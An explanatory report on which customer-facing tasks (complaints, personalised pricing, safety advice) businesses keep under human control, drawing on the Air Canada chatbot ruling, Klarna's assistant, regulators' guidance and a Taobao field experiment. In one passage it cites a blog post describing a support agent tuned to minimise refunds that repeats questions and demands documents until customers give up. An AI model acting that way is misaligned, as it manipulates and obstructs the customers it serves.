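# Where AI automation of customer-facing tasks should be withheld: complaints, per-customer pricing and safety-related advice

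## The three kinds of task and the reasons for keeping a person in charge

Customer-service automation is the use of software for work whose result reaches a customer directly, such as an answer, a price or a refund decision. For a long time this meant phone menus and scripted chatbots that matched a question to a stored reply. Most new systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that produces answers in ordinary language. Many can also change bookings, cancel subscriptions and issue refunds. A business that installs one has to decide which tasks it may complete without a person. People often want staff to keep three kinds of task: handling complaints, setting prices that differ from one customer to the next, and giving technical or safety advice. They give quite different kinds of reasons, some of which weaken as AI improves.

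### From answering to acting

Fini, a company that promotes AI support software, distinguishes between explaining a refund policy and paying a refund. To explain the policy, the system only has to look something up, but to pay the refund, it has to change a record in the payment system. DeepL sells an AI agent for this work, meaning a system that carries out steps through other software instead of only producing text. According to DeepL, the agent reads the customer's message, checks the account and subscription, compares the request with company policy, pays the refund and writes to the customer.

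There are few good figures on how much of this work runs without staff. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, reported in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that businesses already use agents to handle service requests and process refunds, mostly within narrow limits and commonly with a way to reach a person. According to ETV Bharat's *ఏఐ సేవలపై కస్టమర్ల అసంతృప్తి* (2026), Cresta, a vendor of AI for contact centres, says that AI resolves only 9% of support conversations alone, while AI and people resolve 76% together. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers and found that 58% of those who use generative AI had used it to complete a task. That figure probably overstates what companies' own systems do, because customers were about three times as likely to have used a general assistant such as ChatGPT as a company's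 chatbot in their latest service contact.

### Four levels of automation

The same agent can run with more or less supervision. The four levels below are enough to describe supervision in customer service, with a request to refund a $60 pair of shoes as the example.

| Level | What happens to the refund request |
|---|---|
| AI drafts | The AI looks up the order and suggests a reply. An employee decides, edits and sends. |
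| AI acts after approval | The AI prepares the refund and the reply. Both take effect once an employee approves them. |
| AI acts, handoff available | The AI pays or refuses the refund. The customer can ask for a person, who ideally receives the record of the conversation. |
| AI acts alone | The AI pays or refuses the refund, and the customer has no route to a person. |

Autonomous action begins at "AI acts, handoff available", the first level at which a decision takes effect without a person approving it beforehand. Withholding a task means requiring that approval, so an AI system may still do most of the work on the task.

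*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this kind back to an old ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the role left to the user, from operator, who directs everything, to observer, who can only watch. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult someone before each action. They think the lowest level suits work where errors have serious consequences, or where leaving a person out would raise questions about who is accountable.

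Their scheme has one user, but customer service involves two people with different interests. The customer makes the request, and the employee could approve it for the company. A customer who clicks "confirm" has supervised the agent in one sense, but nobody at the company has looked at the case. In the four levels above, only supervision by the company's staff counts.

Dayos, a company that sells business automation, mixed levels when it automated its internal IT requests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's information technology and media regulator, IMDA, describes the method. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent handled password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, with an audit every two weeks. Another 30% needed an engineer's approval,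 and the agent did not handle the last 10%, which included security changes. These requests came from employees, who are easier to reach and compensate than customers, but the same scoring would work on customer messages.

### The three categories

A complaint is a customer's statement that something went wrong and that the company should put it right. A customer who writes that a vase arrived broken, the day after the wedding, is complaining, whereas "where is my parcel?" is a question. The company may owe a refund by law or contract, which it can determine by applying rules. It may also offer a goodwill payment, meaning money or credit beyond what it owes, but rules usually don't cover that decision.

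Per-customer pricing means showing different customers different prices for the same item at the same time, for any reason. For example, two colleagues look up the same hotel room for the same night at the same moment, and one sees $140 while the other sees $155. The difference could come from a random test, or from one of them haggling with a chatbot. If the seller used data about the two customers to set the prices, the practice is personalized pricing, which critics and several laws call surveillance pricing. Dynamic pricing changes prices over time with supply and demand, and both colleagues may see the same price at any given moment. Some laws, however, use "dynamic pricing" to mean personalized pricing.

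Safety-related advice is advice that can lead to injury, illness or an unlawful act if it is wrong and the customer follows it. For example, a customer might ask a hardware shop's chatbot which wire goes to which terminal of a new light switch. The subject of a conversation is a poor guide to these consequences. Advice on repainting a bedroom becomes safety-related if the customer mentions that the old paint may contain lead. A shop can therefore give safety-related advice without planning to, as the hardware chain Bunnings did when its chatbot explained illegal electrical work.

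### Where the advice comes from

Lists of tasks to keep away from AI are common, but few contain all three categories. *Before AI, check the workflow risk*, by the small online seller DataPackMarket, comes close. It lists complaints, "pricing or binding quotes" and health decisions among the things a first AI project should not be in charge of, but offers little support for the choice.

Most of the longer lists come from vendors. Loris, which published *5 areas to avoid using AI agents in customer service*, sells AI analysis of service conversations, so it gains when businesses worry about what their agents are doing. The five areas are regulatory complaints, upset customers, troubleshooting that calls for judgement, valuable customers who want to cancel, and recommendations that drive sales. Pricing is not among them. Loris reports that 10% of new customers ordered again after a bad first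 contact with an AI agent, against 40% after a good one with a human. It credits the whole gap to emotional connection, but the gap could come entirely from the difference between bad and good service. Lorikeet, which sells support AI, gives narrower advice. It tells businesses to flag messages that could create legal liability as they arrive, send them to a person, and let the AI do only research.

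An AI researcher makes a broader objection in a Bucknell University blog post, *AI Agents should not be used as customer service*, arguing that AI should not be the first point of contact at all. A company can train its agent to minimise refunds or transfers to staff, and the agent will then learn to repeat questions and demand documents until the customer gives up. The post is opinion and does not show that any named company did this. Still, the conflict of interest it describes is real, and it is most serious for complaints, because the company that may be at fault also chooses what the agent optimises. NatWest's head of responsible AI takes a milder view in ITPro's *How viable is AI customer care?*, recommending that companies start with simple, repetitive requests and always leave customers a way to reach a person.

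Official guidance does not ban automating any of the three tasks. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) even uses refund requests as a worked example of what an agent may process, provided that someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the exchanges. The law firm RPC notes that the guidance is not legally binding, but the consumer law behind it is, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. IMDA's framework goes further and recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, including final decisions in healthcare, actions that may trigger liability, and irreversible actions such as making payments or sending communications. Read literally, the last example would require approval for every chatbot reply. But the framework also says that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale, so the business still has to choose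 where to require approval.

### Five separate reasons

People who want a person in charge often mix several arguments together. It helps to separate them because each applies to somewhat different tasks.

The plainest reason to keep a person in charge is the harm an error can do. Twilio's *4 must-ask questions before you delegate to your AI agent* compares a misbooked dinner, which a phone call fixes, with a misfiled loan application, which can leave a mark on someone's credit record. Twilio sells customer-contact software, including the handoff tool it recommends, but its survey of 7,652 consumers is consistent with the comparison. About 79% would let AI process a return or exchange, while 60% would not let it handle a medical inquiry. The returns figure suggests that customers seem content to let AI handle the routine part of resolving complaints.

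An error does less harm if somebody notices it in time to reverse it. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* describes a hypothetical agent that pays a refund and closes the case, after which the finance department discovers that the customer never returned the item. The company at least has a record to check. The three kinds of task differ considerably in how easily someone can notice a mistake. A customer usually knows when the AI has wrongly rejected a complaint and can object, but one who is shown a higher price than a neighbour has nothing to compare it with. A mistake in safety-related advice may go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

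One AI system may give the same wrong answer to everybody who asks the same question, whereas employees make different mistakes, and an average error rate doesn't show this difference. In April 2025, users of the coding tool Cursor were logged out when they changed devices, and a support bot that signed itself "Sam" wrongly told them this was a new policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, describes how the story spread among developers and users reported cancelling before a co-founder publicly corrected it. ITWeb points out that small errors in refunds also add up. The CMA therefore tells businesses to act especially quickly when a faulty agent deals with large numbers of people.

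A different kind of reason is accountability, which means that an identifiable person or company must explain a decision, can change it and bears the consequences. Under UK law, the CMA holds a business responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer. But liability is only part of accountability, and does not by itself give the customer anyone to talk to. ITWeb recommends a named owner for each agent and suggests rehearsing a failure before launch to establish who investigates, who authorises the remedy and who can switch the agent off.

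Some customers also want to be heard. Twilio distinguishes customers who need a task done from those who need someone to listen, and would send the second group to a person. In the Gartner survey, 87% called an option to reach a human essential, although half also said AI made service easier. It is hard to tell how much of this is a wish for human company and how much is a wish for a working solution. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 US adults by Parloa, which sells AI service agents. Only 13.6% trusted AI with complex requests, yet about 85% said they would probably accept a system that solved their problem nine times in ten. If they meant it, many customers who ask for a person mainly want their problem solved.

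### The cost argument as arithmetic

The first of these reasons can be put as a formula. Each contact costs the company something to handle, plus the chance of an error times what an error costs. Automation loses money when

(AI error rate − human error rate) × cost of an error > saving per contact

In an invented example, an employee handles a contact for $6.00 and the AI for $0.50, a saving of $5.50. The employee gets 3% of contacts wrong and the AI 5%, a difference of 2 percentage points. The break-even cost of an error is then $5.50 ÷ 0.02 = $275. If an error costs more than that, the AI's extra mistakes cost more than automation saves.

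Suppose a wrong answer about an order's status costs $10 in repeat contacts and small credits. The AI's extra errors then cost 0.02 × $10 = $0.20 per contact, and automation still saves the company $5.30. For a wiring question, suppose one wrong answer in a hundred leads to a fire or injury costing $100,000. The average error then costs $1,000, the extra errors cost $20 per contact, and automation loses $14.50 per contact. A company that counts only its own refunds and legal bills will get a much lower cost per error than one that also counts the customer's losses.

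The saving could also change. Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved issue, which is more than many offshore staff cost. If the AI's cost in the example rose to $3.00, the saving would fall to $3.00 and the break-even error cost to $150. If the AI replaced an offshore employee who cost less than it did, there would be no saving to offset the cost of errors. In a separate survey by Gartner (2026), only 24% of service leaders could show positive financial returns across their uses of AI.

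If the AI instead errs less often than the person, at 2% against 3%, the left side of the formula turns negative, and no error is expensive enough to make automation lose money. On the wiring question, the company would save its $5.50 and avoid another $10 in expected harm, so the high stakes become a reason to use the AI. This assumes that the two make errors of similar severity, which a business would have to check, because a system that errs less often can still make worse errors. Loris says its five areas should stay with people however sophisticated the technology becomes, but it argues mostly from things that AI agents currently miss. Dayos is more careful and plans to reconsider some of the work it withholds as safeguards improve.

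The formula does not include accountability. A customer who is wrongly refused needs someone who can explain the refusal and overturn it, even if the other 9,999 decisions in ten thousand were right. A company can provide this without having an employee approve every decision beforehand. A named owner and a handoff to someone who can change the outcome may serve the customer better than an approver who clicks through hundreds of cases a day. IMDA warns about such approvers and suggests that companies track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they spend on each case.

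## Air Canada: who answers for what a chatbot says

The best-known ruling on accountability for a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, made the airline pay for its chatbot's wrong answer about a discount on two plane tickets.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduction by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page with a different rule, under which the airline did not accept requests after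 travel was complete.

Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt paid $794.98 for a flight on 12 November and $845.38 for the return on 18 November, and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

Air Canada refused, and the emails went on until February 2023. Moffatt then sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still did not pay the difference. It later said it had provided a $200 goodwill coupon, which Moffatt denied accepting.

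Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which works online and hears some claims of up to $5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. On 14 February 2024 tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

### Negligent misrepresentation, element by element

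Moffatt had no lawyer and named no legal theory, so Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. A seller commits this civil wrong by failing to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. The false statement does not have to be in a contract, so Moffatt did not have to show that a chatbot could change Air Canada's fare rules. Moffatt had to prove that each of five things was more likely than not.

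Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, and Rivers found that it did because Moffatt was buying a service from the airline. The chatbot's statement also had to be untrue or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the statement, and an Air Canada employee had already conceded that it was misleading.

The claim also required the airline to have been negligent. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but gave little reasoning for this. Air Canada mainly argued that the correct rule was on another page of its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the website against another. Rivers did not say what reasonable care would have required, such as how often a company should test its chatbot.

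The claim required Moffatt to have reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare without it, and saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site was wrong.

The last element was loss. Air Canada was best placed to know the bereavement fare but offered no figure, so Rivers used the $380 from the phone call, added taxes and charges, and subtracted the total from what Moffatt had paid. Two sums in the decision are each off by $10, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. Calculated correctly, the tribunal's method gives $670.88.

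### The chatbot as a separate entity

Air Canada argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers paraphrased this as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The "separate legal entity" wording is the tribunal's, though news reports often attribute it to the airline.

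The argument failed because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether a customer read it on a fixed page or in a chat window. Accepting the argument would also have left customers unable to rely safely on anything the airline told them, because an airline can only communicate through employees, representatives and software, and it would have been responsible for none of them.

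Rivers's reasoning fits a chatbot on a company's own site better than an agent that sends emails or makes bookings elsewhere. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports a broader principle from the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* reaches a similar conclusion on the basis of reliance. Even if a chatbot had no authority to waive a fee, the company may be liable to a customer who reasonably believed the waiver, because the company chose the channel, branded it and invited the questions.

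### How much the case proves

The decision binds no other court. MinterEllison's *Contentious AI* calls it "only a small claims decision", though the law firm expects regulators and private litigants to pay more attention to such cases. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says an English court would probably reason the same way, since the tribunal applied old principles to new facts. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but didn't produce them. Rivers therefore never had to decide whether those terms would have protected the airline, and a better-prepared company might defend itself more successfully.

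It is also doubtful that the case involved an LLM. Moffatt used the chatbot almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its system worked. An employee may have written the wrong sentence into a script. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the case as an example of AI making things up, but the decision contains no evidence of that. The decision shows who has to pay for a chatbot's wrong answer, but it provides no evidence of how often LLMs give wrong answers.

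The case is a weak argument for human complaint handling, because people handled this complaint. One of them had the screenshot of the chatbot's answer and agreed that the answer was misleading, but still left the customer to spend another year getting the money.

### Australia: liability without fault

A business can break Australia's ban on misleading or deceptive conduct without being negligent or dishonest. The Australian Treasury (2025) considered whether this was too harsh now that AI systems can "hallucinate" (produce plausible but false statements), and concluded that hallucination was no reason to revisit the ban. In its example, a small firm that rents a support chatbot for $1,000 a month is liable if the chatbot misleads customers, but may be able to recover money from the supplier if the chatbot was not fit for its purpose.

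In *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025), the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces this law, was mainly concerned that chatbots may not describe consumer guarantees accurately. These guarantees are customers' legal rights when goods or services are faulty. The ACCC considered the risk higher without adequate human oversight. Lander & Rogers' *Chatbots on the front line* explains that refunds and returns carry so much legal risk because the ACCC had already sought large penalties from businesses that misstated these rights before AI was involved. ChannelNews' *ACCC Warns Shoppers Over AI-Powered Purchases During Black Friday Sales* reports that the ACCC encouraged retailers to test their systems, correct errors and give customers access to a person when automation cannot resolve a complaint.

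New Zealand's Commerce Commission took the same position on 18 November 2026. News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that a business can be liable if its chatbot promises a refund policy the business does not offer, even if it bought the chatbot from someone else.

Neither regulator tells businesses to keep refund questions away from AI. But Inside Retail's *Why retailers can't escape responsibility for AI chatbots* (2026) suggests that retailers may need a compulsory handoff for anything involving refunds, consumer guarantees, safety advice or large sums. It draws on the Bunnings wiring advice and on Olive, the supermarket chain Woolworths' shopping assistant.

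Olive, Woolworths' AI agent, became briefly famous in early 2026 for telling shoppers about its "mother". Mint's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* reports that the remarks came from scripts several years old, which a customer could probably trigger by typing something that looked like a birth date. The remarks were harmless and apparently not generated by an LLM. The pricing errors found in further testing matter more. An LLM has no access to today's price of milk unless the company connects it to a live database, and a weak connection can produce old prices. An error of a few cents on a basic item is rarely worth a complaint, but a supermarket chain can repeat it to a great many people.

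On 4 December 2026, the Federal Court of Australia found in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Ltd* (2026) that "was/now" price tickets were misleading because Woolworths had not charged the earlier price for a reasonable period. The case was about printed tickets, not Olive, but the ban on misleading conduct covers both.

### Cursor's invented policy

Cursor's support bot is a better example of a chatbot inventing a policy than Air Canada's. According to PYMNTS, the bot falsely told a developer that each subscription now covered a single device, and co-founder Michael Truell later attributed the answer to a "front-line AI support bot".

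Unlike Moffatt, who lost money by relying on a right he didn't have, Cursor's customers believed in a restriction that did not exist. People who are wrongly told they can't do something often leave or give up, and their loss is hard to prove. A shopper might throw away a broken kettle, for example, because a chatbot wrongly said it was out of warranty. Cursor's error came to light because many of its customers are programmers who compare experiences online, which few kettle buyers do.

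### Newer rulings in Munich and Hangzhou

On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements, Heaton reports. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) notes that Google might have escaped liability if it had merely displayed someone else's accusation. In July a US court let a similar defamation suit against Google go ahead without deciding who was right, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs in both cases were the subjects of the false statements, not customers who had relied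 on them, so the cases support the general principle more than they support Moffatt's particular claim.

A Chinese court, by contrast, did not hold a provider to its AI system's promise. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked the system about a university, and it invented a campus. Sixth Tone reports that when Liang showed it evidence of the error, the system promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He sued and lost, and the judgment is final. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system is not a legal subject. According to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*, the system's promise of 100,000 yuan did not bind the provider because it did not express the provider's intention.

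Both tribunals denied that the software was a legal person. Rivers concluded that only the airline could be responsible for the statement, and the Hangzhou court concluded that nobody with legal standing had made the promise. The results are less contradictory than they look. Liang asked an AI system about a third party, a university, while Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, which it can be expected to know. The Hangzhou court also required fault, and found that the provider had taken reasonable care. A Chinese retailer whose chatbot misstates the retailer's own returns policy could not count on the same result.

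### Disclaimers and better grounding

Companies have two common replies to all this: warn the customer, or fix the chatbot.

Song and Wang report that in Hangzhou, the provider's notice about possible inaccuracy counted towards its reasonable care. The Munich court and Rivers, however, were not persuaded by the fact that users could check what they were told. In Australian advertising, a disclaimer can't correct an otherwise misleading message, according to Mondaq's *How can my business avoid misleading and deceptive advertising*. The Australian Treasury still advises businesses to make the limits of their AI clear, which is sensible if the notice changes what customers believe. English law has not yet settled which disclaimers will work, according to Legal 500.

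Retailers are still trying to limit their liability through their terms of use. Wilkins, in *Target Warns That If Its AI Shopping Agent Makes an Expensive Mistake*, quotes Target's terms, which treat purchases by a customer's AI shopping agent as authorised by the customer, although the customer can still try to return the goods. Walmart's terms warn that its assistant's answers may be inaccurate or may address a different question from the one asked. Even if such terms hold up in court, they only move the cost of an error from the company to the customer. A customer who takes the warning seriously has to check every answer, which removes most of the reason for having the chatbot.

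The stronger reply is better grounding, which means making the system answer from the company's current documents and databases instead of from patterns in its training text. Good grounding would probably have prevented Cursor's invented rule and Olive's old prices, and a chatbot that drew on Air Canada's bereavement page would have had access to the correct rule. AI systems are also getting better at this kind of work, so such errors are a poor long-term reason to withhold routine questions from them.

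Some errors would remain, because a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and then apply it wrongly to a particular customer, as Mondaq's article on chatbot authority points out. Moffatt's dates show how easily that could happen. The airline's page excluded requests made after travel was complete, but Moffatt applied on 17 November, one day before the return flight, which was on a separate ticket. On a plain reading, the return ticket may still have qualified for the discount. The tribunal did not discuss this, and a chatbot that quoted the page perfectly would not have settled it.

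### Why liability is not yet a reason to withhold

On the tribunal's reasoning, Air Canada would have owed the same money if an employee had typed the wrong answer. Liability therefore gives a company a reason to use whichever makes fewer costly mistakes, whether that is people or AI, and to set money aside for the rest. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London launched insurance in May 2025 for legal claims from customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product.

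When few customers claim, liability makes a company bear only a small part of the cost of its chatbot's errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same wrong answer, each loses $650, and 2% of them pursue it successfully. The customers lose $650,000 and the company pays back $13,000. If the company used that $13,000 in the cost formula from the previous section, it would count one-fiftieth of the cost of its errors and would automate tasks that it should not. Regulators can narrow this gap with penalties, and companies can do so by checking conversations and contacting everyone who received the wrong answer. A company that will neither check conversations nor contact those customers has a weak case for letting AI decide what customers are entitled to. Compensation is also a poor substitute for prevention when an error could injure someone, so safety-related advice needs a separate argument.

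The case doesn't give a strong reason to have a person approve every answer about bereavement fares, because the loss was a few hundred dollars and Air Canada could have reversed it at any time. A capable person was needed most in February 2023, when the airline knew its chatbot had misled a grieving customer and had to decide whether to honour the answer. Some laws now provide a right to reach a person, but that would not have helped Moffatt, who had already reached one and needed an employee able and willing to approve the refund.

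## Klarna: automating most customer chats, then hiring people again

Klarna, a Swedish payments company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, kept its customer service AI, though its chief executive admitted to lower quality and the company looked for more people. The usual account, that Klarna replaced its customer service staff with AI and came to regret it, is therefore mostly wrong. The case is more useful as a warning about averages. Klarna's published averages had looked good because averages can do so even when a minority of disputes go badly.

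### What Klarna announced and what changed

In February 2024 Klarna announced the first month's results of an assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reproduces the announcement. The assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were about as satisfied with it as with human agents, finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries.

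The 700 is an estimate of work, not a count of people dismissed, and TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* notes that it is unrelated to the 700 employees Klarna laid off in 2022. The estimate implies about 3,300 chats per agent per month, or roughly 150 per working day. A person could manage that only by handling several chats at once, or if many were very short.

In May 2025 chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight when it organised customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". He said customers should know that "there will be always a human if you want". A spokesperson told CX Dive that the chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries and that the new agents would take the harder ones. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the hiring began with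 a pilot of two freelance agents, and that Klarna was still not replacing other employees who left.

CX Dive reports that one of Klarna's aims was to replace the thousands of service workers it was outsourcing, so many of the new recruits would take over from other people rather than from the AI. This weakens Futurism's account of Klarna scrambling to hire back the workers it had cut. Futurism's claim that Klarna was short of staff is better supported. In September 2025 Klarna moved employees from marketing, engineering and legal work into customer service, according to *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025), which relies on a Business Insider report citing three employees. Klarna would have had little reason to do this if it had enough people answering customers.

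CXM's *AI-Powered Bank Klarna Shows off the Power of Intelligence* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Klarna's AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million. Its workload was 22% higher than in February 2024, but its share of the total work may not have grown, since Klarna's active customers increased by 28% in 2025 alone. In November 2026 the company began testing another assistant, which handles returns and bookings for customers.

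### How much of the saving came from AI

Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Fintech Takes, which took these figures from the company's listing prospectus, points out that the assistant only launched in February 2024. The larger drop, $47 million in 2023, therefore came before the launch.

Later figures are better evidence for the AI. Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing for investors, reports that these costs were $51 million in the last quarter of 2025, up from $46 million a year earlier. But the cost per active customer fell from 50 cents to 43 cents, in a year when Klarna was adding people for difficult cases. The category covers more than chats, so the AI may not account for the whole fall.

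Headcount is a weaker measure because it covers the whole company and leaves out the outsourced workers who did much of the customer service. Banking Dive reports that Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 and 3,422 two years later, and the filing gives a total decline of 49% by the end of 2025.

Klarna may also come to ration human support by what customers pay. Sacra's investor research note *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* says Siemiatkowski described human support as a "VIP" service, and predicts that Klarna will reserve its best agents for paid memberships and valuable customers. That would be hard to reconcile with the promise of a person for anyone who wants one. It would also be a poor way to allocate staff for complaints, because someone billed for a parcel that never came needs a capable person whether or not they pay for a membership.

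### How averages hide failed disputes

Suppose a company handles 1,000 chats a week, of which 900 are routine questions and 100 are disputes, such as one over a charge for returned goods. The company then moves all the chats from employees to an AI system.

| | Average rating (of 5), before → after | Average minutes, before → after | Unresolved chats, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 routine questions | 4.2 → 4.3 | 10 → 1 | 45 → 9 |
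| 100 disputes | 3.7 → 2.8 | 20 → 25 | 20 → 55 |
| All 1,000 chats | 4.15 → 4.15 | 11 → 3.4 | 65 → 64 |

The number of unresolved disputes has almost tripled. Failures have also become more expensive, because a lost dispute can leave a customer paying for something they don't have. A manager who sees only the bottom row will still think the change went well, because the rating is the same, chats take less than a third of the time, and one fewer customer leaves without a solution.

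Klarna's comparison of customer satisfaction has another weakness. Ivanova quotes Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it made nothing up, recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. If it passed on most difficult problems, human agents were earning the same satisfaction score on harder work, which would mean they were doing better than the assistant.

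Repeat inquiries are ambiguous too, because customers who give up don't come back, just like customers whose problems were solved. A company also can't assume it will hear about its failures. In a survey by Qualtrics, which sells customer-feedback software, only 29% of customers told the company after a bad experience and 30% told nobody, according to SHRM's *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks*. To know how its disputes are going, a company has to count them separately and check a sample of the outcomes, including ones nobody objected to.

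### Which contacts chatbots resolve

The most often quoted figures on chatbot resolution rates come from Gartner (2023), whose work a New York City proposal on customer service still cites. Among customers who used a chatbot at some point, 58% of those making a return or cancellation got it resolved, compared with 17% of those with a billing dispute. Gartner surveyed 497 customers between December 2022 and February 2023, when few companies could have been using LLMs for customer service, so the figures mostly describe scripted chatbots. They also include customers who went on to speak to a person. There is no matching figure for customers who never used a chatbot, and billing disputes may be hard to resolve without one too.

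The gap between the two kinds of contact is more believable than the exact percentages. Comm100, which sells chatbots and benefits from high numbers, reports that its customers' chatbots resolve 75.2% of chats in banking and finance. It says the rest tend to be disputes about a particular account or transactions that require an identity check. A better AI agent that can pay refunds can settle some disputes itself, and newer tests such as ServiceBench measure how well LLMs handle complaints directly.

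Gartner (2024) found that even when customers called an issue "very simple", they fully resolved it through self-service only 36% of the time. Self-service here includes websites and help pages as well as chatbots. Sending every dispute to a person would not help customers whose simple issues went unresolved.

### Complaints to the Better Business Bureau

The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American organisation that collects complaints about companies, published a study of AI in customer service in June 2026. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* reports that more than 90% of nearly 20,000 reviews mentioning AI were negative, and that complaints mentioning AI or automation rose from 22,351 in 2023 to 25,372 in 2024 and 33,809 in 2025.

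The 90% doesn't measure how often the AI fails, because customers with a bad experience are more likely to mention AI in a review. People rarely write a review to say that a chatbot changed their delivery address, and they may not notice that it was AI, but someone stuck in a loop with one has a reason to mention it. Suppose 100,000 customers use an AI system and 5,000 of them are unhappy with it. If 1 in 50 of the unhappy customers writes a review that mentions AI, there will be 100 negative reviews. If 1 in 10,000 of the happy ones does, there will be about 10 positive reviews. About 91% of the reviews would then be negative, although only 5% of the customers had a bad experience.

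Selection of this kind doesn't by itself explain a 51% rise in complaints over two years. But far more companies were using AI by 2025, and nobody can tell from these counts whether the failure rate rose or fell without knowing how many conversations took place. "Automation" could also cover an old phone menu.

The study is better evidence of the problems customers have when AI service fails. Customers complained that they could not get a problem solved or reach a person. A regional head of the BBB told Stolz, in *BBB Study*, that AI "isn't necessarily the problem". The BBB also cites a poll of nearly 16,000 consumers in which 82% preferred a person even if the wait was the same, according to Quad Cities Business' *BBB survey finds consumers have negative sentiment for AI* (2026). In practice, the wait for a person is usually longer, and avoiding it is much of what customers gain from AI.

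### A field experiment at Alibaba

Better evidence comes from a randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats handled by 647 workers in August 2024. For the second half of the month, a randomly chosen group of workers supervised an LLM agent that answered standardised requests, and still handled everything else themselves. The other workers had no agent.

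Across all of Taobao's chats, customers' ratings did not change significantly. Ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale for requests considered suitable for AI, which were under 6% of the total. They rose by 0.09 points for the rest, apparently because workers had less routine work and gave those customers more attention. Much as in the invented example, the overall average hid a decline, but it also hid a benefit of automation for customers whose problems stayed with people.

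The researchers then compared the chats that the agent handled with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| What happened in the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | −0.86 | None detected |
| Software called in a worker because the agent could not solve the problem | 44% | None detected | None detected |
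| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | −0.52 | −3 percentage points (weak evidence) |
| Software called in a worker because the customer was frustrated | 9% | −0.93 | +6 percentage points |

The chats that the agent finished alone come closest here to a success for full automation. They were much faster than human service and led to no more repeat contacts, which suggests that the agent solved about as many problems. But customers rated them far lower, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the agent's style of communication. Companies can probably improve that.

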